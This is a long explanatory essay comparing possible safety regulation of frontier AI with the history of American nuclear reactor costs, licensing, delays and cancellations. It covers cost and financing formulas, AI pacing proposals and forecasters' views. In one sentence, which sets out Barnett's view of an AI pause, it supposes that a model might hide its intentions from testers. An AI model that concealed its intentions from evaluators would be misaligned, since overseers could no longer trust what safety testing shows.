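# Could safety regulation slow frontier AI the way nuclear construction slowed?

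## How reactor costs are measured and how frontier AI is developed

American electricity companies built nuclear reactors fairly quickly and cheaply in the 1960s, but slowly and at great expense by the 1980s. After an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, no company in the United States began building a new reactor until 2009. Some AI forecasters expect safety regulation to have a similar effect on frontier AI, the models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Others answer that regulation was only part of the reason reactors became slower and more expensive to build, or that an AI model differs too much from a power station for the comparison to hold. The disagreement is largely about money and time, so this section explains how engineers and economists measure both for a reactor, and what an AI company does between acquiring chips and releasing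 a model.

### The American figures

The main cost figures come from a data set of 349 reactors in seven countries that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) uses it to put the cost of an American plant at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants that came into service after Three Mile Island, both in 2010 dollars to remove general inflation. A large reactor has a capacity of about a million kilowatts, so its price rose from about $1 billion to about $11 billion. Reactors took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s. By the late 1970s, 150 to 200 months was routine, and several plants took more than 250.

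Eleven thousand dollars per kilowatt is the top of the range, though. St. Lucie-2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the same data from the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. Average costs also rose less steeply. The US Energy Information Administration's 1986 *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* gives an average of about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966 or 1967 and about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 or 1975, a rise of a little over fourfold, in 1982 dollars and with financing included. The agency counted only plants due to enter service by the end of 1986, so some of the slowest projects are missing and the true average must have risen somewhat more.

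Utilities bought some of the 1960s reactors under "turnkey" contracts, in which the manufacturer delivers a finished plant at an agreed price. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, warn that these cheap plants, of 600 to 800 megawatts, are a poor guide to the 1,000-megawatt reactors of the 1970s. An elevenfold rise is therefore the increase from the cheapest years to the most expensive plants. A typical utility saw a smaller increase, though it was still ruinous by the industry's standards.

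### Licensing, financing and building a reactor

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to make heat, which raises steam to drive a turbine. The danger continues after shutdown because, as the think tank IFP explains, the radioactive material keeps giving off heat, so the cooling systems have to work even in a badly damaged plant, or the fuel may melt and release radiation. Governments have therefore controlled the technology from the start.

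Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to control nuclear energy in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*, gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. Congress broke up the agency in 1974, and in 1975 the new NRC took over its regulatory role but not its promotional one.

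For every reactor behind the headline figures, the utility needed a construction permit before it could build and an operating license before it could run the plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the current process. The applicant files a safety analysis that includes the proposed design, site data, and an account of how the plant would behave in hypothetical accidents. The agency's staff review it, an independent advisory committee of reactor experts gives its opinion, and the staff prepare an environmental impact statement. A public hearing follows before a board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members, and members of the public can petition to join it as full parties.

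After receiving the permit, the utility builds the plant. It then submits a second safety report on the final design, which the staff and the advisory committee also review. There is a hearing at this stage only if someone with an affected interest requests one. Lochbaum (2014) notes in *Nuclear Licensing* that each of the two steps was a legal process in which opponents could challenge a plant. The NRC added a combined license in 1989, too late for the plants of the 1970s. It joins the construction permit to a conditional permission to operate.

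Most American utilities were private companies with local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices. A utility sold bonds and shares to pay its contractors, and it could usually recover the money from customers only once the plant was running. It bought the reactor from one of four manufacturers (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, or Babcock & Wilcox). The rest of the plant, including the containment building that surrounds the reactor, was built on site over several years.

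### Overnight cost, indirect cost and the learning rate

Plants take different lengths of time to build, and their owners borrow at different rates, so analysts often compare plants by overnight cost. This is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in a single night and so paid no interest. The $1,000 and $11,000 figures are both overnight costs.

Overnight cost is made up of direct and indirect costs. Direct costs cover the materials, labor and equipment that go into the plant itself, such as the reactor vessel, the turbine and the concrete. Indirect costs cover supporting work, including engineering, supervision, inspection, administration and temporary buildings. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses a federal database that divides the overnight cost of one standard type of Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts,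 which makes it possible to examine which parts of a plant grew more expensive.

The learning rate measures how cost changes with experience. Economists assume that unit cost follows a power law, C ∝ x^(−b), where x is the total amount ever built. Each doubling of x then multiplies cost by 2^(−b), and the learning rate is the percentage saved:

learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of capacity. An international forum on advanced reactors assumes a rate of about 6% for plants of a standard design. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a rate of −115% from 107 American plants, meaning that cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of national capacity. At that pace, three doublings make a plant almost ten times as expensive. Repeating one design did not help either. In three of the four standard designs that American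 utilities built in the largest numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

The learning rate formula relates cost only to cumulative construction, so the rate also reflects whatever else changed while the fleet grew, such as plant size, safety rules and wages. A negative rate therefore doesn't show that builders became less skilled. Koomey and colleagues add that nuclear power has no single learning rate, since each country built under its own laws and institutions.

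### How delay becomes cost

A utility that borrows to build a reactor pays interest for years before it sells any electricity. This cost, called interest during construction, grows with every year of delay.

Suppose the overnight cost is C, the utility spends it evenly over T years, and interest compounds continuously at a rate r. In a short interval dt the utility spends (C/T)dt. Money that it spends at time t gathers interest for the remaining T − t years, and so has grown by a factor of e^(r(T−t)) when the plant opens. Adding up all the intervals gives

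total cost = C × (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

For a plant with an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt, the formula gives these totals:

| Building time | At 5% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5,700 | $6,500 |
| 8 years | $6,100 | $7,700 |
| 12 years | $6,900 | $9,700 |
| 15 years | $7,400 | $11,600 |

A plant that takes twelve years to build contains the same steel and concrete as one that takes five, but at a 10% cost of capital it costs its owner about 50% more.

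Real projects do not spend evenly, and the cost of a delay depends on when it happens. A year lost before the first concrete is poured costs little, because the utility has borrowed almost nothing. A year lost at the end, when the plant is complete and waiting for permission to start, adds interest on the entire sum. In the twelve-year case at 10%, that year adds about $1,000 per kilowatt, a fifth of the overnight cost. Delay can also raise the overnight cost, because engineers and supervisors stay on the payroll as long as the site is open.

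The Energy Information Administration split the $2,400 rise in its averages into about $1,800 of overnight cost and about $600 of what it called time-related cost, which covers financing and any rise in construction prices beyond general inflation. The time-related share is smaller than the table would suggest because inflation in the 1970s was so high that the real interest rate on reactor loans, the rate after subtracting inflation, was below zero in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates were high after 1981, and plants begun in the mid-1970s and still unfinished were affected most.

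Koomey and colleagues think that comparing reactors by overnight cost, which excludes interest, has no economic basis, because long construction and heavy borrowing are part of what makes reactors risky. By their figures, for example, the French program cost €83 billion without interest and €106 billion with it. Their objection is right about investors, who have to pay the interest as well. But overnight cost is the better measure of how much work and material a plant took. Both numbers are needed to judge the effect of safety rules, because a rule can add work and also lengthen construction.

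### How a frontier model is made

A frontier AI company's main physical input is compute, the computing power it uses to train, test and run its models. Compute comes from very large numbers of specialized chips, which the company owns or rents. The chips sit in data centers that need land, cooling and a lot of electricity.

The company spends part of its compute on experiments. Researchers, now with much help from AI systems, test changes to a model's structure, data or training method, mostly at small scale, and keep what works. Once they trust a recipe, they commit a large block of chips to a training run. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data as the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.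 Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and decline some requests.

Testers measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and check whether it behaves as its developers intended. Employees often use the model for coding and research before any customer does. Finally, the company releases it. Most leading American companies run the model on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run.

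Internal use has become the step that most affects the speed of development, because companies use the new model to help build its successor. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial interest.

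### Where a rule can apply

A government can regulate each of these steps. It can deny a data center a building permit or grid connection, restrict chip exports, or limit the compute a company devotes to AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers the last approach.

Rules can also apply to the model itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the results are bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes controls that start earlier. Passages quoted in Lifland's response for the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,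 Part 2”* (2026), call for a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and for a government power to stop either. Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by the forum contributor annawang, notes that such a wait could block outside release, internal use or the training of further checkpoints, depending on how legislators write it.

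Permission to begin training a model would resemble a construction permit, and permission to release it would resemble an operating license. A company's internal use of an unreleased model has no good counterpart, since a utility cannot run an unlicensed reactor for its own purposes. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. As of December 2026, American law has nothing like a construction permit for models. The state laws that Amodei mentions, in California, New York and Illinois, are about transparency.

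### Ways to slow a technology

A government can slow a technology, deliberately or not, in four ways. It can raise costs by requiring thicker containment walls or more safety staff. It can add time through reviews, hearings and waiting periods. It can impose a ban or a moratorium, which is a legal halt to new approvals or construction, usually described as temporary. Or it can reduce demand. For example, a utility that expects slower growth in electricity use orders fewer plants, and an AI company that cannot sell to hospitals or banks has less revenue to spend on chips. These effects interact. Delays to a reactor add interest costs, and high enough costs lead to cancelled orders even without a ban.

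Amodei calls the policy "pacing", which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt to training or technical progress.

Delays can also be either one-off or ongoing. After a one-off delay, progress continues at its old speed and stays a fixed time behind its old path. If progress slows down instead, the gap keeps growing. With a one-off delay of six months, a level of capability that would have arrived in T years arrives in T + 0.5 years, whatever T is. If progress runs at a fraction k of its old speed, the same capability arrives in T/k years. At three-quarters speed, what would have taken three years takes four, and what would have taken six takes eight.

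American reactors took longer to build, and utilities also stopped starting new ones. If every plant takes seven extra years but utilities keep starting the same number each year, completions pause for seven years and then resume at the old pace. If utilities stop starting plants, the fleet stops growing.

For AI the two shapes are harder to tell apart, because several steps run at once. Late in 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This was a one-off delay to one step, and research continued in the meantime. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

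Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's simulation with a 60-day wait before each new AI system could assist research. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrived about four months late. The delay is longer than a single wait but much shorter than the sum of all the waits, because researchers carry on with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. These results come from a simulation, and nobody has yet tested them against a real rule. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give an extra year or two.

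## The view that regulation stopped nuclear power and could stop AI

Some forecasters have expected regulation to delay AI for much longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and nuclear power is their main precedent. Matthew Barnett, who then wrote about AI forecasting on online forums, made the argument in 2021 and had in mind a delay of about 20 years. Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, which looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, argued in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that rules could stall AI for decades while the rest of society carried on much as before.

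### Barnett's forecast of a long delay

In 2021, Barnett gave three reasons to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on a huge scale, later than most forecasters did. New technologies usually take decades to spread, and researchers tend to mistake success at one task for general ability, as many did with computer chess in the 1950s and 1960s. His third reason was regulation, with nuclear power as the example.

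Barnett reasoned that AI would have to take over much of management to transform the economy, and so would make many decisions that no human had approved. He doubted that politicians, voters and ethics committees would let this happen. Cars, airplanes and computers faced few rules when they were introduced, but governments tightly regulate nuclear power and human cloning, and many engineers refuse to work on such technologies for fear of a public backlash.

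Barnett also thought that governments were capable of slowing AI. The forecast he was responding to treated computing power as the main constraint on progress. If that is right, progress depends on chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Limits on manufacturing one product have more precedent than the stay-at-home orders that governments had just imposed on more than half the world's population during the 2020 pandemic. He answered the argument that no country would hold back in a race with the example of Bertrand Russell, who had once thought that only a world government could stop nations from developing and using nuclear weapons, though events had not borne him out.

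Some readers replied that governments can slow the use of AI by employers or hospitals much more easily than research inside a company. Politicians get angry about software that already affects voters, and seldom about what engineers are testing. This is a serious problem for anyone using Barnett's forecast, because he was forecasting an economic event. He later dated transformative AI by the first year in which world output grows more than 30%. Rules that kept AI out of workplaces could postpone that year without delaying dangerous models. Barnett accepted in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) that AI could be general and dangerous well before it could produce such growth.

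### From a temporary halt to a lasting one

In 2023, after tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Barnett considered what might happen if they succeeded. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep it legal but regulate it so strictly that almost nobody builds it, which is how he described American nuclear power. Utilities are still allowed to build reactors, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990. Or governments could keep extending a halt meant to be short. His example was Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in Japan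 in March 2011. The moratorium became part of a plan to close every German nuclear plant, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

Barnett expected a pause on AI to be extended by default. If a pause ends only when developers prove their systems safe, it may never end, because a model might hide its intentions even from careful testers. Chips and ideas would also accumulate during the pause, so capabilities could jump as soon as training resumed. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump, making governments more reluctant to end it. People worried about their jobs would also have reasons to keep the pause in place.

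Germany is a weaker model for AI than it looks, because its opponents of nuclear power had been organizing for decades. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Heninger, traces the movement to local protests against a plant at Wyhl, which grew into national organizations including the Green Party. Germany began building no new reactors after 1982, and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided on a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to it after Fukushima. Biologists, by contrast, soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves combining genes from different organisms. The German case is therefore better evidence about moratoriums backed by a political party and an established movement than about moratoriums in general.

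### Heninger's argument from 1978

Heninger asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no reactor started from then on in the United States would be completed until 2023. Five years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The listener might well have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, the NRC kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer profitable. Nuclear power stayed at about 20% of electricity, and the economy grew through other industries.

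The 45-year figure somewhat overstates the halt, as Heninger admits. It runs from the start of construction at Shearon Harris in North Carolina to the completion of Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia. The gap between construction starts was at least ten years shorter, and utilities also finished reactors they had already begun. Still, the halt was very long, and it did not require a new world order.

Heninger was responding to people who thought that stopping AI for long would require something drastic. Barnett had argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state, since any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Heninger thought they were making the same mistake as the listener in 1978, who assumes that only a dramatic event can stop an important technology.

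Heninger also had to explain how rules in one country could hold back a whole field. Most invention in an industry happens in clusters in a few cities, and these clusters depend on capital, educated workers, the rule of law and the hope of profit. If regulation destroys one of them, he argued, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. His evidence is that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He thought copying was much harder to prevent than invention, because the design exists and everyone can see that it works.

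The old designs are consistent with Heninger's explanation but do not prove it, since an industry may also keep a design for decades because it is good enough. American rules clearly did not stop other countries from building reactors, and France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. A similar pattern in AI would mean that the most advanced models stopped improving while existing ones kept spreading. Whether research would move abroad instead depends on rivals' abilities, which differ greatly between reactors and AI.

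Heninger thought AI would be easier to regulate than many technologies in one respect. At several stages of its supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so a rule needs to cover only a few firms. Training a leading model also takes a lot of expensive hardware, which officials can track. Heninger conceded that better algorithms might reduce the hardware needed, but expected algorithms to improve much more slowly once money and talent had moved to other industries.

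He gave less convincing answers to two other worries. AI researchers can work from anywhere, but he noted that American prosecutors have pursued people far beyond the country's borders. AI also promises enormous profits, but he argued that politicians in 2023 could not tell those promises from the hype around any other technology. That second answer is much weaker now that investors are spending so much on AI. *The axis of US decline* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will together make $5.3 trillion of capital investments from 2025 through 2030.

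### The regulatory ratchet

Heninger calls what happened to American reactors a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators add and tighten rules but seldom remove them. This can destroy an industry even if nobody intends it to. Heninger could not tell whether the NRC's rules grew because the agency had no stake in getting plants built, or because activists deliberately used them to slow construction.

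A new rule costs most when it is introduced after construction has begun, and Heninger considers such changes especially damaging. If a regulator decides, when a plant is half built, that its pipes must withstand a stronger earthquake, engineers have to redo finished calculations, contractors have to replace installed supports, and inspectors have to check everything again. Meanwhile, the utility pays interest on all the money already spent.

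Changing rules also raise financing costs, because lenders charge more interest when they can't tell when a plant will open or what the regulator will require by then. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, from the free-market think tank AEI, describes lengthy and uncertain approvals as an obstacle that does nothing for safety. For a plant that takes eight years to build, raising the interest rate from 5% to 10% adds about a quarter to the total cost. If the changing rules also stretch construction to twelve years, the total is almost 60% higher than it would have been at 5% over eight years.

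Regulators have little reason to loosen rules. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from Heninger's case studies, points out that regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong but little credit when it goes well. Nobody blames them for the benefits lost when they don't approve a plant.

High costs then lead utilities to order fewer plants. Builders get less practice and engineers get fewer chances to try new designs, which helps keep nuclear power too expensive to attract orders. This is the least certain part of the mechanism, because American costs were rising even while builders were still getting plenty of practice. Rules may have tightened faster than builders learned, or builders may have learned little from practice.

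AI regulation could plausibly ratchet up. A legislature might require tests for help with biological weapons, add cyberattacks after an incident, and later insist that companies repeat all the tests on every checkpoint. A company that had just finished a training run would then have to go back and test again. No official would gain by dropping a test. The learning effect is more doubtful for AI. AI Impacts notes that developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable with little deployment, whereas nuclear engineers learn to build plants mainly by building them.

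### What the United States gave up

A technology that nobody wanted would be a poor precedent for AI, so AI Impacts tried to measure what Americans lost by not building reactors. Heninger took the annual US electricity supply, about 4 billion megawatt-hours, and assumed that a fifth of it could have come from new nuclear plants instead of coal. He then estimated that, under better regulation, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal:

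0.2 × 4 billion MWh × $20 per MWh = $16 billion a year

The $20 figure comes partly from a comparison with South Korea, where reactors cost about a quarter as much to build as in the United States. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so if American construction costs fell to the Korean level, a price of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to 150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60. By the same investment bank's figures, coal costs between $70 and $160, and natural gas between $40 and $70.

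Heninger also estimated that replacing that much coal would avoid about 20,000 premature deaths from pollution and $30 billion of climate damage a year. Replacing natural gas instead would avoid about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year, with almost no direct saving on electricity. He concludes that American rules cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year and cause thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. For Germany, he cites a study which found that closing half the country's nuclear plants added $3.4 billion a year in costs, including climate damage, and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth only $0.2 billion a year.

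The American estimate assumes that better regulation could have closed the whole gap between Korean and American construction costs. But wages, management and builders' experience also differ between the two countries, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise in American costs came from safety rules.

Even if the numbers are right, they show that a society can pass up large benefits, which is different from companies passing up large profits. Cleaner air would have helped millions of people slightly, but no utility could have charged them for it. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who could have captured the value. It expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create. The four companies in the Goldman Sachs forecast would be investing an average of almost $900 billion a year, more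 than fifty times Heninger's $16 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but firms with so much at stake have far more reason to fight a ratchet than utilities had.

### Hopes and fears about the same outcome

Heninger described a future without powerful AI as imperfect but quite livable, and thought a halt might be worth the sacrifice if AI could cause human extinction. Some supporters of a pause want it to lead to lasting restrictions on any system whose developers cannot show that it is safe.

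Barnett thought an indefinite pause would be a mistake because it would delay medical and economic progress and might require oppressive enforcement. The blogger Scott Alexander was more worried. In a 2023 passage that Heninger quotes, he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a century without AI would bring death or severe decline at more than 50%. All three took seriously the possibility that regulation would hold AI back for a long time.

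James Pethokoukis, who writes in favor of economic growth and new technology, fears a repeat of what happened to nuclear power. In *The axis of US decline*, he argues that many of the same activists now oppose nuclear power, data centers and AI. His example is the Sierra Club, a large environmental organization that still opposes nuclear energy and has little good to say about data centers. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he complains that opponents of growth have held a very strong position in American society for half a century. He offers this as a warning and doesn't predict that AI will stop.

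People who want opposite outcomes agree on this forecast, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain it. But their agreement adds less evidence than it might seem to, because nearly all of them are reasoning from the same few cases, and a misreading of American nuclear history would mislead them all. Approvals can also resume when investors are interested enough. Pethokoukis reports that TerraPower received a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming in March 2026, and that electricity demand from AI data centers is making small reactors attractive to investors.

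### The objection that the argument proves too much

A critic told Barnett in 2021 that his reasons for expecting delay would apply to almost any technology, including smartphones, reusable rockets and 3D printing. Regulation, slow adoption and overconfident researchers could have delayed all of these, the critic argued, but nobody would have predicted a 50-year wait for each of them. Someone could also have made the same case 40 years earlier and predicted a 50-year wait for AI, which would have left only ten years to go in 2021.

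Barnett answered that he was adding evidence other forecasters had left out, and had never meant to offer a complete forecast. That reply supports his claim that regulation should push forecasts later, which the critic already accepted, but it doesn't justify the size of the delay he argued for. The critic thought Barnett's three reasons together added perhaps five years.

Heninger replies more convincingly that although most technologies face no ban, most are also much less frightening than AI. The technologies that governments and professions have held back tend to be alarming ones, such as biological weapons, genetic modification of human embryos, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Smartphones are therefore not a counterexample, because his argument applies only to technologies that frighten people.

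Public fear of a technology is still not enough for regulators to stop it. A reader pointed out that governments had also failed to stop alcohol, illegal drugs and online piracy, and suggested that people can produce these cheaply and without being noticed. Reactors are expensive and hard to hide, and so is frontier training, at least while it needs huge data centers. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form, that regulators have a real chance of stalling a technology if it frightens people and only a few visible producers can make it.

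No one knows how good that chance is. Heninger looked for technologies that people had resisted despite their benefits, so his list can't be used to estimate how often such resistance fails. He doesn't claim that it usually succeeds, and he attributes effective bans to concerted effort.

### How the forecasters' views have changed

In December 2022, Barnett revised his own forecast in *Updating my AI timelines*. Language models had reasoned better than he expected, and he thought AI would speed up its own development. He still believed other forecasters underrated regulation, but now expected it to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20. His median date for transformative AI, after allowing for delays and other disruptions, was 2047.

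By 2025 Barnett had moved further. He had joined Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the three argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that nobody can prevent full automation. They consider nuclear power a poor test of whether societies can refuse a technology, because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They conclude that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology with overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

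Their company would profit from full automation, and the essay ends by advertising jobs there. Their point about substitutes is still good, and it explains why Americans could stop building reactors without running short of electricity. The history of nuclear weapons is less one-sided than they suggest. Heninger counts about ten countries that have them, far fewer than could build them, and notes that the most powerful bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) rejects their determinism and argues that societies can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

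Barnett has changed his mind, but he still accepts that regulation can cause delay, so a slowdown could still be substantial on his view. Alexander now gives regulation a large role too, though at a later stage. In *My AI Opinions* he calls regulation a very strong argument for expecting advanced AI to take longer to spread through the economy.

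## The view that reactors stopped being built for other reasons

Heninger's argument depends on the claim that the NRC's rules made new reactors unprofitable. A rival account is that American utilities would have stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s even under far lighter rules, because they had ordered more power stations than they needed and could no longer finance them. The dates fit this account well. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 41 in 1973, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They ordered four in 1975 and none after 1978, so the market had collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Tighter licensing did not deter utilities at first, either. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, a court forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review environmental effects much more thoroughly, and the two record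 years for orders followed immediately, though utilities may not yet have known what the new reviews would cost.

### Electricity demand after 1973

Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The effect on orders was much larger than the change in growth suggests. A utility that needs about ten years to plan and build a plant has to order for the demand it expects ten years ahead:

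at 7.1% a year: 1.071^10 ≈ 1.99, so it needs 99% more capacity

at 2.6% a year: 1.026^10 ≈ 1.29, so it needs 29% more capacity

The need for new plants falls by about 70%, even though demand never stops rising.

Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the recent trend, without allowing for the price of electricity or the state of the economy. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made fuel expensive, raised electricity prices that had been falling in real terms for two decades, and slowed the economy. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, close to half the capacity they had ever ordered. They still had more plants than they needed, with spare capacity at peak demand rising from 21% in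 1973 to 33% in 1982.

Researchers for the Energy Information Administration asked utilities why they had cancelled each of the 100 reactors, or took the reasons from state commissions' decisions. Many utilities gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
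| State refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities did not blame regulation alone for any of the cancellations. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO on power plants of every kind, also listed slower demand first and finance second among the causes. The utilities' explanations call for some caution, because a utility that wanted customers to pay for an abandoned plant had to convince a state commission that it had spent the money prudently. It therefore had a strong incentive to blame events outside its control rather than its own mistakes.

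Weak demand also can't explain why utilities cancelled so many more reactors than other plants. They cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same years. Reactors were more vulnerable to cancellation because they cost more, took longer to build and had less predictable budgets.

### Expensive money and cheaper fuels

Utilities needed to borrow more just as borrowing became expensive. Private utilities raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% in 1980, while the interest rate on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% to 13.4%. Inflation kept real rates low for much of the 1970s, but utilities still had to pay the higher interest in cash. By 1981 the average utility's shares were worth only 70% of the book value of its assets, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor reduced the value of the existing ones, and managers could protect their shareholders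 by building less.

State commissions made this worse by being slow to approve higher electricity prices. This was price regulation, so lighter safety rules would not have changed it.

Finance was only part of the problem. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had no difficulty borrowing, but it abandoned four part-built reactors on a single day in 1984. Power Magazine reports that the utility cited lower demand and much higher construction costs as reasons for dropping two of them.

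Utilities that did need a large plant increasingly chose coal. Between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, the real cost of a coal plant roughly tripled, and that of a reactor rose more than fivefold. By 1984 OTA judged that a typical new reactor would produce more expensive electricity over its life than a typical coal plant, though the cheapest reactors could still compete. Utilities chose coal because reactor costs had risen so much, and safety rules may have caused part of that rise, so coal is a weaker independent cause of the slowdown than demand.

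Natural gas is a stronger rival today. An article that the Cato Institute published in 2022 estimated the lifetime cost of electricity from a reactor built for $4,000 per kilowatt, less than half what recent Western projects have cost. The electricity cost about the same as coal power, but more than power from an efficient gas plant at every gas price considered. Cato is a libertarian think tank, so sympathy for regulators probably doesn't explain the result. But the article didn't consider construction costs below $4,000, so it doesn't show whether reactors could have competed if their costs had stayed near the level of the 1960s.

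### Larger reactors in dozens of designs

Utilities had also ordered large reactors before anyone had much experience of running them. At the end of 1967 the United States had nine working power reactors totaling about 1,000 megawatts, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978). Utilities had ordered 52 more in the previous two years. A typical reactor ordered in the mid-1960s was about 600 megawatts. By the mid-1970s it was 1,000 or more, as much as the entire 1967 fleet.

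The prices that set off this rush were misleadingly low. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than coal there. Manufacturers sold 13 plants on such turnkey terms by mid-1966 and probably spent far more on them than they charged, but later buyers paid the full cost.

Because the industry grew so quickly, engineers discovered problems when dozens of similar plants were already under construction. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the cables of several backup safety systems at once, and the NRC wrote new fire rules in response. Some of the rules that made reactors more expensive were therefore a result of building too many too soon, and lighter rules would have left the faults in place.

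The industry was also poorly organized to learn from its mistakes. More than 60 utilities bought reactors from four manufacturers and hired more than ten engineering firms to design the rest of each plant. Pielke points out that this produced dozens of distinct designs, with little knowledge passing between them.

Experience did help companies that built repeatedly. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, whose results OTA reports, found that estimated costs fell by 8% to 10% for each site on which a utility had already built. The cost of plants under construction in 1983 ranged from $840 per kilowatt at Duke Power's McGuire station to about $3,500 at Long Island Lighting's Shoreham, in 1982 dollars and without interest. The NRC regulated both companies, so federal rules alone can't explain the fourfold difference. Part of it came from higher wages and shorter building seasons in the Northeast,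 and slow builders also had to comply with more of the rules introduced during construction.

If knowledge stayed inside each company, that would help explain why Eash-Gates and colleagues found costs rising as the national fleet grew, and why the first plant of a standard design was usually the cheapest. A shared design was of limited use when a different utility and a new workforce built each copy.

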